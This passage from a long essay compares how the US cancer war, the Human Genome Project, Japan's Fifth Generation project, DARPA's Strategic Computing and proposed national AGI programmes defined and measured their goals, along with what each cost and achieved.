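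In July 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would cost to bring the target date for ending cancer deaths forward to 2010. Von Eschenbach said about $600 million a year on top of the institute's $4.8 billion. He listed programmes the money would fund, including 15 more cancer centres, and Specter said he liked the specificity. But the list did not show how these programmes would end cancer deaths.

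That November the directors of the country's cancer centres told von Eschenbach they were frustrated with the goal. *Scientists, Advocates Voice Objections To Von Eschenbach's Conflicts, 2015 Goal* (Goldberg, 2005) includes an interview with John Mendelsohn, who ran the M.D. Anderson centre in Houston. He objected that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so any drug that would make a difference by 2015 had to be close to discovery already. He and his colleagues proposed to write an honest "blueprint" of what doctors could achieve, a word he chose because blueprints have no timelines. But von Eschenbach described the same work as setting milestones for 2015.

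By May 2006 Andrew von Eschenbach was running the Food and Drug Administration and had stopped mentioning the goal in speeches, according to *Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People* (Goldberg, 2006). His successors at the institute disowned it, and Harold Varmus, a later director, said the claim was not based on reality, according to Big Think. Von Eschenbach told MedPage Today, in *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), that the statement had been the biggest mistake of his life, though he still thought the idea was right. He had left the institute a decade earlier and risked little by admitting this, but no one had conceded as much about the goal for 2000.

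His target of zero deaths by 2015 was the clearest of all the cancer targets, but its precision was of very little use because nobody knew how to reach the target.

### Two Moonshots

In January 2016 President Obama set up a White House task force on cancer under Vice President Joe Biden, whose son had died of the disease the year before. Biden described the aim of this Cancer Moonshot as making "a decade's worth of advances in five years", but the goal included no unit for measuring advances. To check whether it had been met, someone would have to know how much progress ten ordinary years would have brought and decide whether five years had brought as much. Congress funded the effort until 2023, though nobody had a way to make that comparison.

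In *A 'Cancer Moonshot,' You Say?*, Leaf (2016) thought the comparison with Apollo left out what had made Apollo work. His example was the Crawlerway, the 3.5-mile road that carried the rockets to the launch pad. It was somebody's job to know that NASA would need such a road and to get it built. Cancer research lacked equivalents, such as common standards for data, good collections of tissue samples, and a better way of getting patients into clinical trials, which fewer than 5 per cent of patients joined. Each of these is an output that the government could specify, pay for and inspect.

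Biden, by then president, relaunched the Moonshot on 2 February 2022 with a goal of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years. The relaunch came with no additional spending, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The war on cancer at 50*. The American Cancer Society's 1996 challenge had called for the same reduction over the same number of years, and the country had only half met it.

Even researchers who support the goal have described it in different ways. *Shifting the Cancer Screening Paradigm* describes it as cutting mortality by at least 50 per cent, while *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented* describes it as cutting the *number* of deaths by that much. The second is much harder because the population is growing and ageing.

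There is little evidence that either is possible. Banik, Ruan and colleagues studied the same target for Canada in *Shooting for the Moon* and estimated that current measures could prevent around 30 per cent of cancer deaths by 2050. The rest of the targeted reduction would have to come from new advances.

In spring 2022 Congress also gave $1 billion to ARPA-H, a new agency for high-risk health research that covered diabetes and Alzheimer's disease as well as cancer. The historians Grazia De Michele and Caitjan Gainty argued in Undark that Biden was repeating Nixon's mistake of trusting in money and bold research while neglecting the causes of cancer outside the body, and that his mission seemed "destined to fail". That is too strong, because the target is measured by the cancer death rate, which has been falling for three decades, though the rate would have to fall about twice as fast as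 it has to meet the target.

The money for the first Moonshot is gone, and as of 2026 it is unclear whether the Trump administration still treats the 2022 goal of halving the cancer death rate as national policy. A president's goal does not bind the next president, and the 2022 goal never had a budget that Congress could defend. The administration sought a deep cut to the cancer institute's 2026 funds, which would have been hard to reconcile with the goal, but Congress refused.

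### Why the misses cost so little

| Target | Fall needed each year | Money attached | Result | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer institute, 1984: halve the death rate, 1980–2000 | 3.4% | Over $2 billion a year requested by 1990 | Missed | Nobody |
| Cancer Society, 1996: halve the death rate, 1990–2015 | 2.7% | No government money | Fell 26% | The society, in a published review |
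| Von Eschenbach, 2003: no suffering or death by 2015 | No steady rate reaches zero | $600 million a year more, to finish by 2010 | Missed | Von Eschenbach, in an interview |
| Moonshot, 2016: ten years' advances in five | Not stated | $1.8 billion over seven years | Nobody can judge | Nobody |
| Cancer Society, 2019: cut the death rate by 40%, 2015–2035 | 2.5% | No government money | Due in 2035 | – |
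| Biden, 2022: halve the death rate in 25 years | 2.7% | None | Due in 2047 | – |

The National Cancer Institute's 1984 plan needed smokers to quit, families to eat less fat and doctors across the country to change how they treated patients. NASA had owned its rockets and employed its astronauts, but the institute controlled none of these people, so it could hardly be blamed when they did not change. Its budget did not depend on the result either. Congress kept increasing the budget while the death rate rose and then fell.

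Cutting cancer research as a penalty for too many cancer deaths would have made little sense anyway. Congress could more sensibly have tied money to things the institute could deliver, such as Leaf's data standards, and used the death rate to guide where to spend it.

The people who set the dates had also usually left office before the dates arrived. DeVita left 12 years before his deadline, von Eschenbach nine and Biden 22. Kennedy could not have been president at the end of the 1960s either, but NASA still existed and still had to land on the Moon. At the cancer institute, each new director could quietly drop the last one's promise. The American Cancer Society kept its target for two decades, and Byers, who had helped calculate it, was still available to lead the review.

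## The Human Genome Project: an exact target in biology

The Human Genome Project set an exact target and met it between 1990 and 2003. One of the two American agencies in charge was the NIH, the cancer institute's parent. Defenders of the cancer programme can blame much of its record on biology. They might say that rocket engineers work from known laws, while nobody fully understands a living cell, so no wording of the goal would have saved the programme. The genome project's success shows that biology can't be the whole explanation.

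A genome is all of an organism's DNA. DNA is a long chain built from four kinds of chemical units, called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion bases, and sequencing it means finding their order.

### Three billion bases at a dollar each

When biologists first proposed the project in the mid-1980s, David Baltimore estimated that it would take 100 years. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*, he would have been about right if the technology had not improved after 1985. The geneticist David Botstein warned a 1986 meeting against "mindless big science".

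*Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), by a National Research Council committee that included Botstein, estimated that a skilled worker could sequence at most 100,000 bases a year and would cost a laboratory about $100,000 a year. Sequencing three billion bases would therefore take 30,000 years of work and cost $3 billion. The estimate was rough, and no one had yet kept up that pace for long, but a critic could check its figures and identify any that were wrong. Nobody could have done this with the cancer forecast that Senator Yarborough remembered.

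The committee recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, on top of existing research budgets. Laboratories would start mapping the chromosomes immediately but put off large-scale sequencing until they had made several successive five- to tenfold improvements in the methods. The committee decided against sequencing at once in a few large centres, because the existing methods were too slow and expensive, and against leaving the job to ordinary research, which might never finish it.

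Some biologists objected that only about 5 per cent of the genome carries instructions for making proteins, so most of the effort would go into sequencing DNA with no apparent use. The committee answered that picking out the useful parts first would eventually take more work than sequencing everything, and that the rest probably held important control sequences. Sequencing the whole genome also made the goal easier to check, because people can agree more easily on whether a laboratory has sequenced everything than on whether it has sequenced the important parts.

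### The price of a base

The report won over most of the critics, according to Time's *The Gene Hunt*, and Baltimore came to approve of the project. Botstein joined its advisory committee but wanted to test its progress and "slap it down if it becomes a monster". The first five-year plan gave him a way to test that progress.

The NIH and Department of Energy's plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), put the current price of sequencing at $2 to $5 per finished base, meaning one whose accuracy had been adequately confirmed. The agencies aimed to cut this to 50 cents within five years, and they would not consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome until the price had fallen that far.

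| | Price per finished base | Three billion bases at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, 1988 | $1–2 | $3–6 billion |
| Estimate, 1990 | $2–5 | $6–15 billion |
| First target | 50 cents | $1.5 billion |
| Final target | Under 25 cents | Under $750 million |
| Achieved, November 2002 | Under 9 cents | Under $270 million |

The last two prices come from the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. The estimate rose between 1988 and 1990 although the machines had improved, so the two groups were probably counting different costs.

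The price of sequencing a base was a proxy measure, but it was tied directly to the goal, because halving the price also halved the cost of sequencing the remaining bases. Andrew von Eschenbach's count of published cancer papers had no such connection with cancer deaths. The falling price also reflected growing sequencing capacity. According to the Department of Energy, the project took four years to produce its first billion bases and less than four months to produce the second.

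The plan also set other numerical targets. Geneticists were to place 600 to 1,500 markers along the chromosomes, and by September 1994 they had placed 3,000. For a second kind of map, the agencies proposed using short DNA sequences that each occur only once in the genome as landmarks. Any laboratory could look for these sequences to check a rival's map, a safeguard that the virus programme's contracts had lacked.

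In 1993 the agencies replaced the plan two years early because they had nearly met its goals, even though Congress had never given them the $200 million a year they had assumed. In 1998 they reported meeting all the major goals of the second plan.

The price was a seriously limited measure because it covered only the bases that laboratories could read, and there were stretches of DNA that nobody could read at any price.

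### What "finished" meant

The 1988 committee would have allowed one error in every 1,000 bases. The coding parts of human genes come in pieces averaging about 200 bases, so at that rate roughly one piece in five would have contained a mistake. By 1998 the project had adopted a limit of one error in 10,000 bases, which would leave a mistake in about one piece in fifty.

Gaps were harder to deal with. Laboratories read DNA in fragments of a few hundred bases, and computers join the fragments where they overlap. If a pattern repeats thousands of times, the fragments look alike and nobody can tell how many copies there are or how they fit together. Centromeres, the narrow regions where the two halves of a duplicated chromosome join, consist largely of such repeats.

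A short piece of DNA had counted as "finished" when its sequence had no gaps or doubtful letters. Mardis, McPherson and colleagues explained in *What is Finished, and Why Does it Matter* that this definition did not suit whole genomes, and that when scientists first discussed the project, nobody planned to sequence the centromeres. But the official goal in 1990 was "the complete sequence of human DNA".

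The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 1998), the NIH's arm of the project, set a goal of finishing the complete sequence by the end of 2003, with no more than one error in 10,000 bases. Laboratories were to record the size and position of any gap they could not close. According to a footnote, the finished genome meant the portion that "can be stably cloned and sequenced by current technology", and centromeres and similar regions might not be ready in time.

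The new deadline was two years earlier than the old one and fell on the 50th anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix. Representative Rooney had also picked an anniversary as the deadline for cancer, but the genome planners could say what meeting theirs would require. Laboratories had completed only about 6 per cent of the sequence, but they already had the technology and needed to expand their capacity two- or threefold, to at least 500 million bases a year.

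By 2001 the sequencing centres had agreed on detailed rules for the difficult regions. NHGRI's *Standard Finishing Practices and Annotation of Problem Regions* (2001) includes standard labels for these regions. A laboratory that could not work out a stretch of repeated DNA, for example, had to label it "unresolved tandem repeat". The labels showed scientists who used the data where it was weak.

### Complete in 2003, and again in 2022

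In June 2000 the international consortium announced a working draft. It covered 90 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome but had about 150,000 gaps, and only 28 per cent of it met the finished standard. On 14 April 2003 NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) announced that the project had met all its goals. The sequence covered 99 per cent of the gene-containing regions, against a target of 95 per cent, and had fewer than 400 gaps. An independent group later rechecked a sample and found about one small error in every 100,000 bases, a tenth of the rate the standard allowed.

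The 99 per cent figure excludes most of the repetitive regions. The 2003 sequence covered only about 92 per cent of the whole genome, according to BioWorld's *Telomere to telomere the human genome is done*. The day after the announcement, the journalist Tabitha Powledge wrote in *Human genome project complete* that it was "not completely complete", and perhaps never would be.

The project still had a good claim to have finished. With about 94 per cent of the work still to do, its managers had named the regions they might leave out, so gaps in those regions did not mean the project had missed its target. In 2003 they stated how many gaps remained and why.

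The phrase "current technology" was the target's weak point because it excused laboratories from sequencing any stretch of DNA that their methods could not handle. The cancer programme's goal had a similar weakness, since nobody could ever show that it had missed "the earliest possible time". The error limit, the named exceptions and the 95 per cent target restricted how far laboratories could use the genome clause as an excuse, although the 1998 sequencing goal does not include the 95 per cent figure, and it is less clear when the project settled on it.

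The public also heard that the genome was "complete" more often than it heard that parts were missing. Before the last regions were finished, the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The (near) complete sequence of a human genome* said that people had underappreciated the missing part since the first drafts. The updated reference sequence still had 161 million unknown bases. A new consortium, using machines that read much longer fragments, published the last 8 per cent on 31 March 2022. This had taken almost twice as long as the first 92 per cent, according to *The human genome is, at long last, complete* (2022), which called the earlier declaration of completion "a tad premature".

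### Under budget

NHGRI also announced in 2003 that the project had cost $2.7 billion, less than the $3 billion promised to Congress. Both figures are in 1991 dollars. Without adjustment for inflation, the yearly sums in the Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to about $3.8 billion. Adjusting for inflation was fair, because the 1990 plan said that the $200 million a year would rise with prices.

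The comparison is also less fair because the $2.7 billion was only American money, and in 1998 the two agencies expected to produce only 60 to 70 per cent of the sequence. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, and other foreign partners paid for most of the rest. But according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, human sequencing took only a small fraction of the American budget. The money also paid for work on mice, flies and worms, new technology, and studies of the ethical and legal questions. Even the unadjusted total for the whole American project was less than the cancer institute's appropriation for 2003 alone.

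### The promised medicine

The project's supporters promised better health from the start. The 1988 committee expected maps of the genome to lead quickly to major benefits, including new ways to diagnose and treat hereditary cancers. In 1990 the agencies wrote that the project would help doctors understand and eventually treat many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases. They put this in the introduction to their five-year plan, but none of the plan's goals concerned patients.

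President Clinton's budget set a performance goal of sequencing one-third of the genome by the end of fiscal 2001. Nextgov's *Crunching through the human genome* (2000) reported the goal along with the hope that the work would help doctors treat diseases that had eluded cures, such as cancer. Officials could tell the next year whether they had met the sequencing goal, but the hope had no number or date.

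When the project was completed in 2003, NHGRI reported that scientists had identified more than 1,400 human disease genes, up from fewer than 100 in 1990. This measure came closer to medicine, but finding the gene behind a disease does not treat anyone. Francis Collins, who led the project, said only that the promised medical advances could now come significantly faster.

Later judgments of the project depended on what people counted. Wellerstein expressed doubts about its tangible outcome in 2013, ten years after it was completed. *Billion dollar babies of the human genome*, in The Scientist, reported on a study from about the same time that put the project's economic output at $796 billion, or $141 for every federal dollar. Collins, by then director of the NIH, called this "a pretty amazing return". The study counted sales, jobs and wages in genomics and related industries, some of which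 would have existed anyway, and did not measure how many patients got better. In 2022, nearly twenty years after completion, reporters could say exactly how much of the sequence had been missing, but there is no comparable figure for the project's medical benefits.

Meeting the target did not close the institute either. Its budget was $428 million in fiscal 2002, and it requested $478 million for 2004. In *Whither NHGRI?*, Powledge (2003) expected the institute's new list of tasks to keep it running for decades. One task, developing a technology to sequence any person's genome for under $1,000, was as exact as the old target, but others, such as finding new methods for the early detection of disease, were as open-ended as the goals of the National Cancer Act.

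### Could the cancer campaigners have done the same?

The genome project shows that a large biological programme can have an exact goal, but it is an imperfect test of whether better wording would have helped the cancer programme. The 1988 committee described sequencing as "ideally an exercise of production, not of research". Biologists knew that the sequence existed and how long it was, and their methods of reading it worked but were too slow. Cancer researchers in 1971 had no comparable knowledge or methods. In this respect the genome project was more like Apollo than like the search for a human cancer virus.

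The Human Genome Project succeeded because its goal was to produce a tool, and it could meet that goal without producing cures. The goal depended on new technical capacities, which *The Human Genome Project*, a history of the federal policy behind it, calls "the reason the genome project exists at all". Scientists first read a sequence directly from DNA in 1971, the year of the National Cancer Act. The sequence was 12 bases long and came from a virus that infects bacteria. Faster methods arrived in the second half of the decade. Benno Schmidt's panel could not have asked Congress to fund sequencing the human genome, because nobody could have estimated what it would cost.

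The panel could have set more modest goals, such as supplying research tools. Managers of the virus programme already knew how to order clean cell cultures and standard viruses, and Congress could have paid for a stated supply of them, open to every qualified laboratory. It could also have funded clinical trials with a set number of patients and a deadline. These goals would have sounded dull compared with a cure, but the genome project's target was dull too, and its supporters made the case for it by citing the 4,000 diseases in the introduction.

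Choosing a tool early is also risky because people tend to choose one they can already describe. In 1971, many cancer researchers would probably have asked for a complete catalogue of human cancer viruses. They could have specified it precisely, but viruses do not cause most human cancers.

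## Two government programmes to build intelligent machines in the 1980s

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a plan for a new kind of computer that would reason, translate between languages and talk with its users. The ministry called this the Fifth Generation project because engineers counted four earlier generations of computers, beginning with machines built from vacuum tubes. Nobody knew how to build an intelligent machine, so the planners chose formal logic, a tool they could already describe exactly.

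In 1982 the Japanese government and Japanese companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the Fifth Generation Computer project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the decade's investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers. Programmers would give the computer facts and rules in a logical language, and the computer would draw conclusions from them.

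According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the work ran in three stages. Engineers first built machines that made one inference at a time, then machines that made many at once, and finally software to use the parallel machines. ICOT wrote the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the previous one, and the size of the budget depended on results. Officials could therefore judge the work regularly, though each new plan started from what the engineers had achieved so far.

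### Counting inferences

The project's main proxy measure was the number of logical inferences a machine could make per second. Suppose a computer holds the facts that Aiko is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yumi. It also holds a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z.

Someone asks whether Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. The computer matches the question to the rule, which splits it into two smaller questions, whether Aiko is a parent of somebody and whether that person is a parent of Yumi. It matches the first to the fact about Aiko and Ken, then the second to the fact about Ken and Yumi. After these three inferences, it answers yes.

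Early in the project, Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues estimated that ICOT's first machine, a workstation for programmers, would make 20,000 to 30,000 inferences a second. At that speed, it could answer the question about Aiko roughly 7,000 to 10,000 times a second. ICOT aimed to reach 100 million inferences a second by the end of the project, enough to answer the question 33 million times a second.

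The measure was very useful for judging hardware but of little use for judging how well a machine reasoned. A machine that reached the target would draw the same conclusions as the workstation, only sooner, including any wrong ones that followed from a wrong fact. It still could not work out that Aiko must be older than Yumi unless someone added another rule. A badly written program that explored thousands of dead ends could also score as well as a good one.

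### Target met, reputation lost

ICOT met the target. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the computer scientist Bibel praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software together. He attributed the machines' speed of 100 million inferences a second to parallel processing, and noted that in a number of cases the speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, called the outcome "a superb result" and ranked ICOT's work with the best in the world. Both men specialised in computing with logic, so they were well qualified to judge the engineering but also likely to favour the approach.

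The engineers built a fast machine and wrote an operating system for parallel computers, a parallel programming language called KL1, a theorem prover, a database system and a program for legal reasoning. Some applications ran hundreds of times faster than on one processor.

Yet most people came to regard the project as a failure, partly because they remembered the promise of machines that would talk. That promise was still unmet after ten years, when ICOT's final overview listed natural language processing among the fields to which its technology would be applied in the near future.

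The other reason is that few customers wanted special machines for logic when ordinary computers were improving quickly and getting cheaper. ICOT had argued that engineers could not get the same results by extending conventional computers, which did one thing at a time. But according to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a two-year follow-on project from April 1993 adapted KL1 to run on standard Unix computers. ICOT gave its software away and closed in March 1995.

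### Japan as a sales argument

The announcement in Tokyo alarmed Americans more than it alarmed the leading experts in the field. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to take the lead in artificial intelligence, and Feigenbaum repeated the warning to Congress. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the American response, reports that one congressional staff member urged the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to spend more than it had requested.

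Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat, later admitting, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." President Reagan signed the funding for the Strategic Computing programme into law in December 1983.

Kahn and Cooper had disagreed for a year about how to word the goal. Kahn wanted to pay for better chips, new computer designs and research on artificial intelligence, and he was confident that useful machines would follow, though he could not say which or when. Cooper told him that Congress would want specific products with dates. Kahn thought this confused research with engineering projects such as Apollo, whose managers had known from the start where they were going. He compared it to asking Lewis and Clark to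 describe in advance what they would find in the American West. Critics of the cancer bill had made much the same objection in 1971.

Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in Washington to his willingness to name applications. He got one for each armed service: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a battle management system for naval commanders. The October 1983 plan combined Kahn's pyramid, which had chips near the bottom and "a broad base of machine intelligence technology" at the top, with the ten-year timeline and milestones that Cooper wanted.

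Roland and Shiman argue that the pyramid and the timeline were incompatible plans. In the pyramid, research at the lower levels would make the applications possible, but the timeline started the applications at the same time as the research they depended on. The applications' managers therefore had to begin with whatever technology was already for sale.

Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that artificial intelligence was as ready as the plan suggested. Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, feared that the programme would waste a generation of the brightest young scientists. But the panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had funded the programme.

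### Three demonstrations

The 1983 plan called for the land vehicle to cover 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, choose its own route, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. The planners calculated that this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist by applying if-then rules. Those of the time had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 rules a second.

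The first tests were much easier. In May 1985 the contractor, Martin Marietta, sent an eight-wheeled vehicle the size of a small truck down a paved and fairly straight road near Denver. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a walking pace, and DARPA claimed that this was more than 100 times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle. The rules let it drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance. By November 1987 it was steering around plastic dustbins and averaging 14 kilometres an hour, four more than the milestone required.

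The engineers met these milestones partly by writing software that suited the test road. Shadows, dirt on the tarmac and low autumn sunlight all confused the vehicle's cameras. One road-following program worked only on flat ground and another only on straight road. A third could handle both hills and curves but ran too slowly on the onboard computers. A subcontractor's routine for avoiding obstacles didn't work in a car park. University researchers were supposed to test new ideas on the vehicle but could rarely use it, because Martin Marietta needed it to rehearse.

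Apollo's managers had also taken shortcuts to meet a deadline, but their goal was the landing itself, so any method that got the crew there and back was good enough. The drive near Denver was a proxy for a general ability to see and navigate, and each shortcut made it a worse proxy.

The day after the successful run in November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University called it "too much demo-driven" and said that much of the contractor's effort went into shopping for existing techniques. DARPA quietly abandoned the milestones and cancelled the vehicle the following April. The army, for which DARPA had supposedly built it, had shown little interest, and one officer complained that something so large, slow and white would be an easy target.

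The naval system fared best. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, DARPA installed software that tracked the readiness of ships and helped staff decide which to send where. By 1987 the navy used it routinely, and it took 90 minutes to do work that usually took the staff 15 hours. The navy had wanted the system and tested each version as it arrived. A related program was used aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, although its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearance and had to guess what information the navy was putting into it.

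The pilot's assistant was to monitor the aircraft, help with navigation and suggest tactics, all quickly enough to be useful in combat. Two teams of companies won contracts in February 1986 and paid half the cost themselves, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. In late 1987, four years into the programme, they were still preparing for their first decisive demonstration.

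### How the goal changed

The programme always had less money than its plan called for. For 1986 the administration asked for $142 million, but after cuts to reduce the federal deficit DARPA had only $104 million to spend. Kahn and Cooper had both left in 1985.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the computing office in late 1987. He believed that artificial intelligence was possible in principle but needed new ideas, and that a crash programme could not produce them. He compared such a programme to trying to row to the Moon, where adding rowers would not help. Before visiting Carnegie Mellon, he asked the researchers there to show what they had achieved in three years, and they prepared figures on speech recognition, navigation and language processing. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement, because he "didn't see any new ideas".

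Both sides had a reasonable case. Carnegie Mellon had made real progress in speech recognition, going from 250 words in early 1986 to 1,000 words, with 95 per cent accuracy, in 1987. But Schwartz wanted to know whether the methods would ever lead to a machine that could understand, and he couldn't judge that from a larger vocabulary. He cut the office's budget for artificial intelligence and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

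Roland and Shiman report that in November 1987, almost four years into the programme, two of DARPA's artificial intelligence managers asked the president of the field's main professional society for help answering their superiors' questions. One of the questions was "How can we tell whether we are succeeding or failing?"

DARPA instead moved money to parallel computing, the part of the programme with the clearest numerical target. Stephen Squires was funding universities and companies to build parallel computers, which he thought could reach a trillion calculations a second by the early 1990s. In 1989 he drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that removed machine intelligence as a separate level of the programme's pyramid and placed it under "software". DARPA never released the plan or formally explained the change to Congress. In December 1991 President George H. W. Bush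 signed the High Performance Computing Act, and Squires's work continued under the name "high performance computing".

Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 without an announcement. Roland and Shiman write that only the accountants noticed. DARPA had spent $1,000,417,775.68 on it over ten years, about as much as Congress gave the National Cancer Institute in 1980.

### What the money left behind

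Defenders of both programmes point to the people the programmes trained and the tools they produced. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped about 100 people earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees in computer science. The programme also paid for the development of Mach, an operating system that Apple later built into its Macintosh software. Carnegie Mellon went on improving its self-driving vans after DARPA cancelled Martin Marietta's vehicle, and by 1995 it had five vehicles.

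These results were useful, though DARPA was already funding computer research before 1983 and would presumably have paid for some of the same work. The parallel computers are harder to assess. They worked, but in May 1993 the General Accounting Office reported that software was still too primitive to make them useful. Thinking Machines, a company that DARPA had favoured, filed for bankruptcy the next year.

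In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen pointed out that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with virtually no financial support while DARPA spent huge sums on artificial intelligence. He wondered what would have happened if the programme had supported networks instead. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Web runs on the internet, whose basic rules Kahn had helped to write with DARPA's money. But networks were missing from the 1983 plan because, according to Roland and Shiman, the DARPA manager Barry Leiner kept his networking work out of the programme to avoid its publicity.

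Another review, *ARPA and SCI*, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature, which is close to Schwartz's view. On this account, the programme looks more like the cancer campaign than like Apollo, since the leaders of both the programme and the campaign promised results before anyone had the necessary knowledge.

### Finishing without an answer

| Question | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
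|---|---|---|
| What observation would show that it is finished? | For speed, 100 million inferences a second. For a machine that reasons and converses, none | For the demonstrations, milestones. For machine intelligence, none |
| Who may make that judgement? | ICOT, with assessments from foreign specialists | Whoever was in charge at DARPA |
| By what date? | About ten years from 1982 | 1993, on the plan's charts |
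| What then happens to the money? | A two-year follow-on, then ICOT closed | It had already moved to high-performance computing |

Both programmes had vague goals but still ended roughly on schedule, whereas the cancer institute's funding has continued for more than fifty years. Patients and hospitals would have fought to save the cancer programme, but in 1993 few people outside the laboratories had a reason to defend research on machine intelligence.

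DARPA had no settled view of what Strategic Computing had achieved. In 1985 a conference participant said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money." In 1992 DARPA asked Roland to write the programme's history, but it withdrew the funding for it a few years later. A new office director had reasoned that a favourable account would look like a whitewash, while a critical one would give DARPA's enemies something to use. Roland found that even veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals.

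The cancer campaigners had also failed to define victory, but people arguing about their programme could at least count deaths. Machine intelligence had no equivalent measure. When a machine passed a test, people saw a fast computer or a useful planning program. The navy's software in Hawaii saved the staff more than 13 hours, but nobody at DARPA announced that this made it intelligent.

Failing a test settled just as little. For a time, researchers could fairly say that computers were still too slow. Then Squires's machines supplied far more computing power, and programs that worked on small problems still failed on large ones. Most researchers concluded that they needed better methods or more modest aims, as the virus hunters had when they could not find a human cancer virus.

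The tests also multiplied as researchers learned more. Kahn had planned a few general-purpose programs for seeing, speaking and reasoning, which the armed services could adapt to any task. Saul Amarel, who ran the computing office before Schwartz, came to think that problem-solving had no universal mechanism, and he shifted money to systems for particular jobs. By 1991, after seven years of work on self-driving vehicles, the Carnegie Mellon researchers had concluded that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, let alone open country, so even "following a road" was several problems, each needing its own test.

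## National AGI programmes proposed or begun since 2024, and the goals they state

Strategic Computing closed in 1993 without anyone settling whether it had made machines more intelligent. About thirty years later, Americans began proposing national programmes in the same field, now called AGI. As far as public reports show, no government had begun a programme to build AGI by late November 2026, though a secret one, like the original Manhattan Project, would not appear in them. The United States does have a federal programme that uses AI to speed up science, and a new task force that must write a report on AI.

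### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended, as the first of its 32 recommendations, that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Congress created the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security, and all twelve commissioners approved the report. Later proposals often refer to this recommendation.

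The commission wanted the government to be able to sign contracts lasting several years with the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of their other work. It left the sum and the date to Congress, although another of its main recommendations included a specific deadline and would give the Commerce Department 30 days to tell Congress about certain export licences.

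According to the commission, AGI generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched ordinary people at everything would arguably meet the first of these two standards, but the second would require a better mathematician and a better negotiator than anyone alive. Even with a perfect test for each standard, the programme's managers would have to know which one to use, because the second could take much longer and cost far more to meet.

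The goal also shifts within the recommendation. Its main sentence proposes acquiring a capability, but the first bullet point under it proposes spending on a scale that suits "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Kennedy and Webb argued about a similar difference in 1962. If China reached AGI first, an American programme to acquire it could still succeed a year later, just as NASA could have met Kennedy's three conditions after a Soviet landing, but a programme for leadership would already have failed. If the Americans reached it first, the programme to acquire AGI could close, while the programme for leadership would need money for as long as China kept trying. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses "anything China has created", which a programme could achieve without reaching AGI.

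The commission also did not say whether acquiring AGI would require the government to own the system, control it, or just be able to buy access like any other customer. The Manhattan Project's bombs belonged to the government, but the commission wanted to pay private companies to develop AGI.

### The case for an Apollo model

Five months later, Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, replied to the commission in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They objected that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, much as the association with nuclear weapons had damaged nuclear power. They also thought the atomic bomb was a poor model for AGI, which would have thousands of uses rather than one.

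They preferred Apollo, which was public and run by civilians. Their programme would produce AGI that is trustworthy, reflects American values, broadly benefits Americans and strengthens national and economic security. To achieve this, it would spread AI through the economy, develop civilian uses, pay for research that companies neglect, study safety and security, build a national store of data, expand energy production, and use diplomacy to keep the rivalry with China from becoming dangerous.

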